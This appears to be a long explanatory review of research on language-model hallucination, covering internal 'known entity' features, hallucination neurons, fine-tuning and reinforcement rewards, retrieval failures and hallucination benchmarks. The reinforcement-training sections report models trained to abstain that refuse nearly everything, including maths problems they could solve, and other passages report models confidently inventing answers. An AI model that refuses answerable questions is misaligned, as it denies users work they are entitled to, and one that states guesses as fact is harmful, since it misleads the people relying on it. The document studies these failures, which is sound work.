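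One prompt used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. When the model was given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. Sentences like this normally continue with a sport, so pretraining favours naming one. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model's reply was an apology for finding no definitive record of such a sports figure.

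Lindsey and colleagues traced the start of that apology. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features received direct input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. "Unknown name" features strengthened the push towards declining, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

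When the prompt instead named Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

The results of the interventions were mostly consistent with this explanation. Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes made the model answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

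A model can confidently invent an answer when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher known for work on deep learning, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than in that prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues turned them down far enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. None of the "known answer" features was active, and switching them on made the model invent a paper.

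Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and interventions generally had interesting effects only when they set features far above their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their account of hallucination is therefore based on a few names in one model.

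### The same idea in open models

Lindsey and colleagues were following up *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied three smaller models with public weights (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other, across all four types of entity.

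Both the "known" and "unknown" features appeared mostly in the middle layers. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strongly activating the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while activating the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The "unknown" feature also weakened the model's attention to the entity's name, and the model needs that attention to retrieve facts about the entity.

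The autoencoders were trained on the model as it was before post-training, yet their features controlled refusals in the finished assistant. This suggests that the model learns to recognise names in pretraining and that post-training links refusals to that recognition. The two Batkin replies are consistent with this explanation.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the test on the smaller Gemma and got the same main result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strong steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%. But that steering pushed the feature beyond any value it had reached on unedited prompts. When they set the feature at the name's last token to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

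They also paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. If the "unknown" feature caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown question into the known one should reproduce most of it. Copying the value raised abstention by about 3 points, or 12% of the gap, which could be due to chance. The test can detect larger effects, since setting a different direction, one for refusing instructions, to a naturally occurring value raised refusals by 29 points.

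A broader measure of familiarity did better in Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li used the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names. Copying this signal from unknown questions into known ones transferred 89% of a 45-point gap. Removing it from the unknown questions eliminated only 7% of the gap, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated. In Gemma, copying the signal transferred 27% and removing it eliminated 61%.

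These results are evidence against a single feature controlling whether the model declines to answer, but they are still consistent with a link between familiarity and declining. They do not test Claude directly, but Lindsey and colleagues also needed unnaturally strong interventions, so the same doubt applies to their findings. The evidence for how the model responded to each name is stronger than the evidence for the proposed mechanism.

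### Hallucination-associated neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons, rather than features, that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They studied six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. They measured each neuron's contribution as the size of its output divided by the size of its layer's total output, averaged over the words that carried the answer. They then trained a classifier to separate right from wrong answers using these contributions, with a penalty that forced it to use very few neurons, and it kept fewer than one in a thousand.

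On new trivia questions, half answered correctly and half incorrectly, these classifiers were correct 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, they were correct 66% to 76% of the time. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", five of the six classifiers scored between 72% and 97%. The one for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, worse than both the random-neuron classifier and chance.

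Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. At higher factors, models generally accepted more false premises, abandoned more right answers when a user objected, and complied with more harmful requests, though the increase was not always steady. Gao and colleagues interpret this as over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they ask for. This explanation differs from mistaken recognition of a name, but both could contribute to the same answer. The neurons also predicted errors in the models before post-training, so the signal arises during pretraining. This fits the statistical argument that hallucination begins in pretraining, but it doesn't show that rare facts produced these neurons.

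A replication by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, gives more support to the claim that such neurons predict wrong answers than to the claim that they control them. In Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, sets of two to nine neurons again predicted wrong answers, but the sets were not unique. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 closely tracked others that the classifier had left out, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections of questions. Silencing the neurons did not improve accuracy, which fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues marked refusals as wrong, so some of that fall may be due to the models refusing more often. The classifier's results may also be inflated, because it could succeed partly by spotting refusals.

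### Whether the signals transfer

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Cavus and colleagues trained a detector on each of three question sets and tried it on all of them:

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedical questions | Tested on web search questions |
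|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Web search questions | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The detector trained on biomedical questions was the best on that subject and the worst on others. It still ranked trivia answers better than chance, but its yes-or-no classifications of them did not beat chance because the cutoff that worked for biomedical questions did not work for trivia.

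*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested harder transfers in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using six subjects: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. Average AUROC was 0.78 within a subject and 0.56 across subjects. This drop overstates how poorly hallucination detectors transfer, because the study counts any wrong label as a hallucination. The finance task asks for the sentiment of a phrase and the code task asks whether a program is vulnerable, and there is little reason to expect a detector of false recall to work on those.

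Transfer also depends on the model. Kazei moved probes, without refitting them, between three sets of factual questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B transfer collapsed. Llama's developers described a post-training stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, and Kazei found nothing similar in the reports on the other two models. That could explain the difference, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with and without that stage. Buyers of a detector built on internal signals therefore need test results from their own model and subject.

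### Does a model know that it is guessing?

When a model guesses, there are at least three questions to test: whether the model contains information about the guess, whether that information affects the answer, and whether the model can report it. The evidence is best for the first. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, counting only questions the model had not declined. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases saying, for example, that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

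Some of this apparent self-knowledge comes from information in the question. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own test, the hidden state improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 points over the question text and its subject and difficulty labels. For Llama 3.2 3B on two established sets of factual questions, it improved them by 21 to 25 points. Predicting whether a model would decline to answer or invent an answer was easier than predicting whether it would be right, with gains of 7 points for Qwen and 16 for Gemma.

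A model can hold information internally that has almost no effect on its answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that a family of Polish models with up to 11 billion parameters wrote fluent biographies of made-up athletes, even though their internal activity indicated almost perfectly that the names were unfamiliar. The models declined only twice, both times at the largest size. The signal reflected familiarity rather than existence, so it was similar for obscure real people and invented ones. It also did not detect errors about familiar names, the kind of error in the Karpathy example.

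Kazei's interventions suggest that the decision to decline can be quite shallow. Pushing Qwen's hidden state toward refusal made every answer open like a refusal, but only about a third actually became refusals. Forcing the model to start with the opening words of a refusal produced refusals at the same rate. The opposite push turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact, so it seems to have changed how the model began its reply without changing what it could recall.

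Models report their own ignorance even less reliably. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma models whether they were sure they knew an unknown entity, the replies leaned towards yes. Two more recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of invented names, according to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026). Reading a model's written reasoning may not show what it knows either. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this reasoning is generated text and not necessarily a record of the computation.

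A model can contain a usable internal signal that it is about to guess, particularly when a name is unfamiliar. That signal often doesn't affect the answer, so saying the model "knows" it is guessing can mislead.

### Questions that should provoke the failure

If familiar names make a model less likely to decline, the riskiest questions combine a familiar name with an obscure fact. Kazei's results support this. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about such events named a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, the model failed about two-thirds of the time and never declined. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

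A deployer can write equivalent questions for its own subject, such as one asking for a specification of the company's best-known product that appears in none of its reports. Each needs a second question asking for a well-documented fact about the same product, because otherwise a system that declines every question would pass.

The test should also include invented names that resemble real ones, such as a product code that is one digit off. If the resemblance is enough to trigger recognition, the model could answer when it should decline, but it may not be enough. In Ferrando and colleagues' examples, "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men" activated the smaller Gemma's "unknown" feature, which should favour declining. A tester should therefore also include plainly invented names and compare the results, without assuming that names resembling real ones are harder for the model.

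Alternative names for real things are worth adding to the test questions. Che and Li found that the smaller Gemma was 11 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Staff who use internal abbreviations may therefore get worse answers than testers who type the full name.

The internal measurements are weaker evidence about a product than the answers to these questions. Most deployers rent a model and cannot see its hidden states; Yu and colleagues note that reading internal signals requires the provider's access. The experiments here also mostly used short questions with no documents supplied, and models far smaller than today's best. Adding a retrieved document may change which features are active. Even a perfect reading of the model would miss faults in the rest of the product, such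 as a badly split document. None of these studies gives an error rate for a finished system.

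## Experiments that change the training or the documents supplied

Some researchers change a model's training or the documents in its input, then count the answers that are right, wrong or withheld. They need all three counts because the hallucination rate alone can make a model look better when it is only answering less often. A model that withheld a random half of its answers would halve its wrong answers, but it would also halve its right ones.

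### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with answers. Several researchers suspected that examples containing facts new to the model would train it to make claims unsupported by what it had learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question many times with varied prompts and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

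The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the fine-tuning examples contained unknown facts, it answered 43.0% of test questions correctly if training stopped at the best point, and 38.8% if training continued until it had memorised every example. The extra training did little harm when the set contained no unknown facts. The damage extended to facts the model had known well. When the set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after full training.

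Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but explained it differently. To test whether fine-tuning teaches a general habit of bluffing, in which case any unknown facts should do harm, they fine-tuned a model on invented places, each assigned to a country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but a million name-like places cut its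 accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes cut it by at most 4. In a smaller test, names that were partly code did an intermediate amount of damage.

New facts therefore seem to interfere with stored facts about similar names, so a model taught that Bergadena is in Greece may start placing Milan there too. This is strong evidence against bluffing as the main cause, at least for these short facts. Interference less clearly explains another of Gekhman and colleagues' results, in which fine-tuning also harmed answers to types of question that were not in the training set.

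Self-distillation reduces interference without relying on refusals. It penalises the model during training for moving away from the answer probabilities of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between words, also protected the known facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Because interference can make a model lose known facts, a company that fine-tunes a model on its latest product sheets should retest it on older products with similar names.

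### Reinforcement training and "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If only right answers score, guessing is always better than declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on four small open models trained on competition mathematics in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, even though every question invited it to reply "I don't know". One problem asked which number someone had erased from a run of consecutive whole numbers, without giving the first number. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

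Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised that model's refusal rate from 8% to 85%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a competition set. The largest drop in accuracy among the four models was 10 points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

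The refusals also spread to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of these. The model may also have begun to decline factual questions it could answer, but the evaluation would not have detected this because all its answerable questions were mathematical.

An unanswerable problem contains a clue that it can't be answered, but an ordinary factual question doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary factual questions and changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with one that depends on whether the model can answer the question. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three rows are averages over four question sets with retrieved documents,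 and the other rows are for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without documents.

| Test | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With documents | No extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents | Right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents | 1, 0 or −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Without documents | No extra training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
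| Without documents | Right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Without documents | 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Without documents | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Rewarding only right answers reduced errors somewhat, because the model got more questions right. The reward of 1, 0 or −1 reduced errors much further but also reduced right answers. With documents, the model answered 8 percentage points fewer questions correctly than under the accuracy-only reward and abstained on 37% of questions. On net, about a fifth of its abstentions therefore replaced a right answer. Without documents, about two-fifths did. Abstaining at random would have replaced a right answer just over half the time, so the model was only moderately good at choosing when to abstain on Natural Questions.

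Gao, Huang and colleagues trace the excess caution to the training method, which compares each answer with others the model gives to the same question. Early in training, many of these groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions score above average, so the model drifts towards abstaining. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing more from that group. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reward led to 83% abstentions and only 11.9% right answers on Natural Questions, against 37.0% right with the accuracy-only reward. KARL rewards abstention only when none of the sampled answers is right. Compared with the simpler reward, it raised Llama's share of right answers by 8 points and its share of wrong answers by 5.

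Small choices in training can lead a model to refuse almost everything. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent without preparatory fine-tuning refused 99.9% of the time when given a reward of just 0.05 for refusing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a penalty so heavy that answering was worthwhile only above 90% accuracy, and the model abstained even on school mathematics problems it had always solved before. When Wei and colleagues replaced their automatic judge, a language model, with simple rule-based marking, the hallucination rate fell to 3.6% of questions, but their scores imply that the model answered none correctly.

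### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training a model to abstain builds in one level of caution, but a trivia game and a pharmacy may need different levels. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to make caution adjustable by stating a confidence threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, hardly responded to the threshold and declined too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. Moon had found a similar weakness in models that only received the rule as an instruction, so training on the rule does not necessarily fix it.

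Wu and colleagues then had the model state a probability p that its answer was right, and left software to withhold answers below a chosen threshold. One of their rewards was:

reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for stating 100% and 0.27 for stating 30%, so stating the accurate probability has the highest average reward. That reward is the square of the chance of being right, so finding a better answer also increases it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) similarly combines a reward for correctness with a penalty for misplaced confidence.

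On hard competition mathematics, abstention improved the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Each figure is relative to the same model without abstention, so the small model did not necessarily make fewer errors than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration matched that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

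The reward used in this method can itself reduce accuracy, although in principle the method need not lose any right answers until the software starts withholding them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed confidence rewards reduced accuracy, mainly on harder questions.

### Four failures with documents in place

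Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, but legal research products that use it still hallucinate. An invented example shows why. A customer asks an online shop's assistant, "How many days do I have to return opened headphones for a refund?" One page in the shop's documents reads, "Opened headphones: refund within 14 days of delivery." Another reads, "Unopened items: refund within 60 days."

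| Failure | Text the model receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right page | "Unopened items: refund within 60 days." | "60 days" |
| The page does not contain the answer | "Opened headphones: refund available." | "28 days" |
| The model follows its training instead of the page | "Opened headphones: refund within 14 days of delivery." | "30 days" |
| The model adds details | "Opened headphones: refund within 14 days of delivery." | "14 days, if you keep the box" |

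In the second row's hypothetical case, the shop never wrote down a time limit for opened headphones, and the assistant should say so. In the other three cases, it should answer only "14 days of delivery".

A tester can tell these failures apart by changing the input, as Huang suggests. If pasting the 14-day page into the prompt corrects the answer, the search was at fault. If the tester changes 14 to 21 and the assistant still answers 30, it is not using the page. Moving the page to another place in the prompt shows whether its position matters. To catch the added condition about the box, the tester needs to compare every claim in the answer with the page instead.

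When a search misses the right page, searching again can help if the question depends on two linked facts, since the first result may supply the name needed for the second search. But Huang warns that if that name is wrong, it can lead the remaining searches to the wrong subject, and the final answer may still be coherent.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues found that models often answered wrongly when the supplied text did not contain the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the text was sufficient, while smaller models often erred or abstained even then. Gemma, an open Google model, answered about 10% of questions wrongly with no text and about 66% wrongly with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues then combined a check for sufficiency with the model's confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. This raised the share of correct answers by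 2–10% among the answers given, because the method was better at choosing which answers to withhold.

Wei and colleagues found a similar effect before any extra training. Across their four question sets, retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model abstained less. Qwen2.5-7B benefited more. Its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%, and it abstained almost as often as before.

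**The model follows its training instead of the supplied document.** Experiments on conflicts between the two disagree partly because researchers create the conflicts in different ways. Huang reviews early work that swapped one name in a passage for another, in which the model's answer depended on the entity as well as on the text. Later researchers instead wrote a coherent false account, and models readily accepted it when it was the only account supplied. A test that changes 14 to 21 in one sentence may therefore underestimate how easily a complete but outdated policy would mislead the assistant.

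Labelling passages as retrieved or written by the model has had small and uneven effects. In ASTUTE RAG, a system that Huang reviews, the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 on a trivia set. Another method, context-aware decoding, calculates the probability of each possible next word with and without the document, then favours words that the document makes more likely. In the headphones example, it would favour 14 over 30. If the page misprinted 14 as 41, it would favour 41, and the answer would be better grounded but still false.

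**The model adds details.** On Fan and colleagues' benchmark, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's overall hallucination rate from about 60% of checked claims to about 30%, but the model still added details that its sources lacked. An added detail can also affect later turns of a conversation, for example if the customer asks what to do without the box.

### Fewer errors or only fewer answers

A confidence filter might replace "30 days" with "I can't find that", while a better use of the page would produce "14 days". Both remove a hallucination, but only the second helps the customer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate these effects by comparing methods that answer the same share of questions, c:

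error rate among answers = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the error rate before any abstention. A is the net number of wrong answers that became right, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Suppose a model errs on 40% of questions and then withholds a fifth of its answers. If it withholds them at random, D is 40% and the error rate stays at 40%. If D is 80%, the error rate falls to 30%. If A is also 5%, it falls to 25%.

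Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, which uses the reward of 1, 0 or −1, in three open models and on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the answers that TruthRL withheld would have been wrong. A filter that withheld answers when repeated samples disagreed in meaning did just as well, at 84.6%, without retraining the model. TruthRL's advantage came from A, which averaged 5 points, meaning that training for abstention had made the models better at answering.

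They therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a probe of the hidden states to withhold doubtful answers. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this method's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The improvement is modest, but a deployer can adjust the filter without retraining the model.

Studies disagree on whether abstention training allows similar control. Zhang and colleagues found that changing TruthRL's reward for abstention barely changed how often the model answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the abstention reward gave direct control. In Wei and colleagues' own test, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 15% to 34%.

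### How far the results carry over

Most of the training experiments used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and short questions. Their exact figures do not reliably apply to other models, even small ones, since the same reward on the same questions produced abstention rates of 54% in Llama and 83% in Qwen. But the incentive to guess does not depend on a model's size.

After training, the wrong answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model that Wei and colleagues trained, fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while right answers stayed at about 51%. They report no version of this model trained with an accuracy-only reward, so their results do not show how many more questions it would have got right with that reward. On the same four question sets, GPT-5 got 65% right and 28% wrong.

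Developers may also have corrected some of these problems already. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew. A company that fine-tunes a current model on its own facts could still bring the problem back.

The findings about document failures apply better to deployed models than the reward findings do, because Joren and colleagues and Fan and colleagues observed these failures in commercial models. Those models have since been replaced, and a newer model's low hallucination rate on closed-book questions does not show whether it declines to answer when a policy page omits the answer. Deployers cannot repeat the reward experiments on a model they rent, but they can remove the refund page, delete the number of days allowed for a refund, or change that number from 14 to 21, and compare the model's answers.

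## Benchmark tests run before a model is released

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and independent testers add their own. Results for the same model can vary widely between tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, had a hallucination rate below 1% in one test and about 38% in another. Both figures can be right, because the tests use different tasks and divide the errors by different totals.

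| What the model receives | What counts as an error | Usual denominator | What the test can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question, with no documents or search | A wrong answer | All questions, or only those not answered correctly | Guessing when the model lacks a fact | Misuse of documents |
| A question about something invented | An answer that treats it as real | All such questions | Failure to notice that the thing doesn't exist | Errors about real but obscure things |
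| A document and a task based on it | A claim that the document contradicts or does not support | Answers or tasks | Added or distorted details | Failed searches, and errors in the document itself |
| Several questions in a row, with an instruction to cite sources | A claim whose source is wrong or does not support it | Checked claims | Links that only look like support, and errors that persist between turns | Uncited claims, and how often the model declines to answer |

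Missing support means different things in different tests. Yu and colleagues point out that if an answer must rest on a supplied document, it fails when the document does not support it. But a tester who searches the open web and finds no source has not shown that the claim is false.

### Closed-book questions

SimpleQA is the simplest case, because the shares of right, wrong and unattempted answers all use the full set of questions as their denominator.

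Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience in 2025 to test knowledge that people use at work. The first edition had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, one question asked which case addressed "remoteness of damage in contract law", and the agent narrowed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Artificial Analysis tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough.

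The models work without documents or search and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades the answers. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three published measures are:

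accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so a model can lead on accuracy and still have a high rate. The table gives results from the first edition and the current one, v1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Some entries are calculated from the published measures, and all are rounded.

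| Edition | Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

In 2025, GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy but was wrong on about half of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly, declined to answer more often and had the best net score. In the current edition, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Out of every 100 questions, it gets nine more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong.

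Which of the two models is better depends on how serious an error is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon ahead. Fable 5.1 would lead only if the penalty were less than about half the credit for a right answer. With a penalty of three points, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Deployers can learn more by recalculating the scores with their own penalty than by relying on the published ranking.

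The hallucination rate can be misleading when viewed alone because it can rise even if a model makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to half of the questions it declined, it still gets 20 wrong, but its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%. A rise can also mean that the model has become worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes Opus 5's 50% rate to a tendency to answer more often when uncertain.

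A very low rate may also mean little. In the last results for the first edition, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and its net score, also zero, would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. No model in that test came close to declining everything, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the current edition but is outside the top three on net score, which implies that it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

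Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. If a model gets 60% right and 20% wrong and declines the rest, answering one more question raises its expected score only if it is at least 77% likely to be right. Unlike the usual scoring, which rewards guesses, the index therefore discourages them, and more strongly than the net score does, even though accuracy has twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

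### Questions about things that do not exist

Testers often ask about invented people, papers or products because the right response is always to say that the thing is unknown, so they don't need an expert to mark the answers. To examine what such questions leave out, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Two groups were about invented artworks and papers, and two used the same wording for real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

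Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to answer wrongly about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles do not appear in the training text, while obscure titles appear just enough to make a model likely to guess. The familiar-name experiments on model internals fit this explanation, although Fan and colleagues did not test it directly.

A test made up only of invented things could therefore make a model look safer than it is. Passing it is still informative, since current models sometimes claim to recognise invented people. The effect of reasoning varied between developers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained much more on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

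### Answers from a supplied document

When a model must work from a supplied document, a tester can check every claim against that document. Vectara ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents, and has rebuilt its test with a larger, harder collection to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A good result shows that a model can stick to a text it is given, but not that a product's search will find the right text.

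A test can supply documents and still miss hallucinations. In GDP.pdf, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis runs, models answer questions about 4,592 pages of professional documents. An automatic judge then checks whether each answer includes the points on a required list. Because the judge is not given the documents, it cannot check any extra claims against them.

Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, includes that comparison. An AI agent receives the documents for one of 120 private tasks and produces the legal work. One model then flags statements in that work that seem to contradict the documents or have no basis in them. A second model rechecks each statement against the same documents and can dismiss the flag. If any material hallucination remains, the whole task scores zero.

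This standard is strict, and closer to professional work than a quiz is. However, its hallucination check covers only the supplied documents, not citations to case law and statutes, so it could miss an invented precedent, the error for which lawyers have paid fines. The published average number of hallucinations per task also excludes runs that the agent abandoned or that produced nothing readable, although those runs score zero on the main measure.

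### HalluHard: conversations with citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard for longer answers, in which a model makes many claims and cites a source for them. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from a set that researchers had already used to test legal research products, and 50 more are based on California bar exams. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have 5 to 30 citations and half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir, and one example is a request for five Scala libraries that keep a cluster of computers synchronised in a particular way.

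Another model generates the user's two follow-up questions from the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

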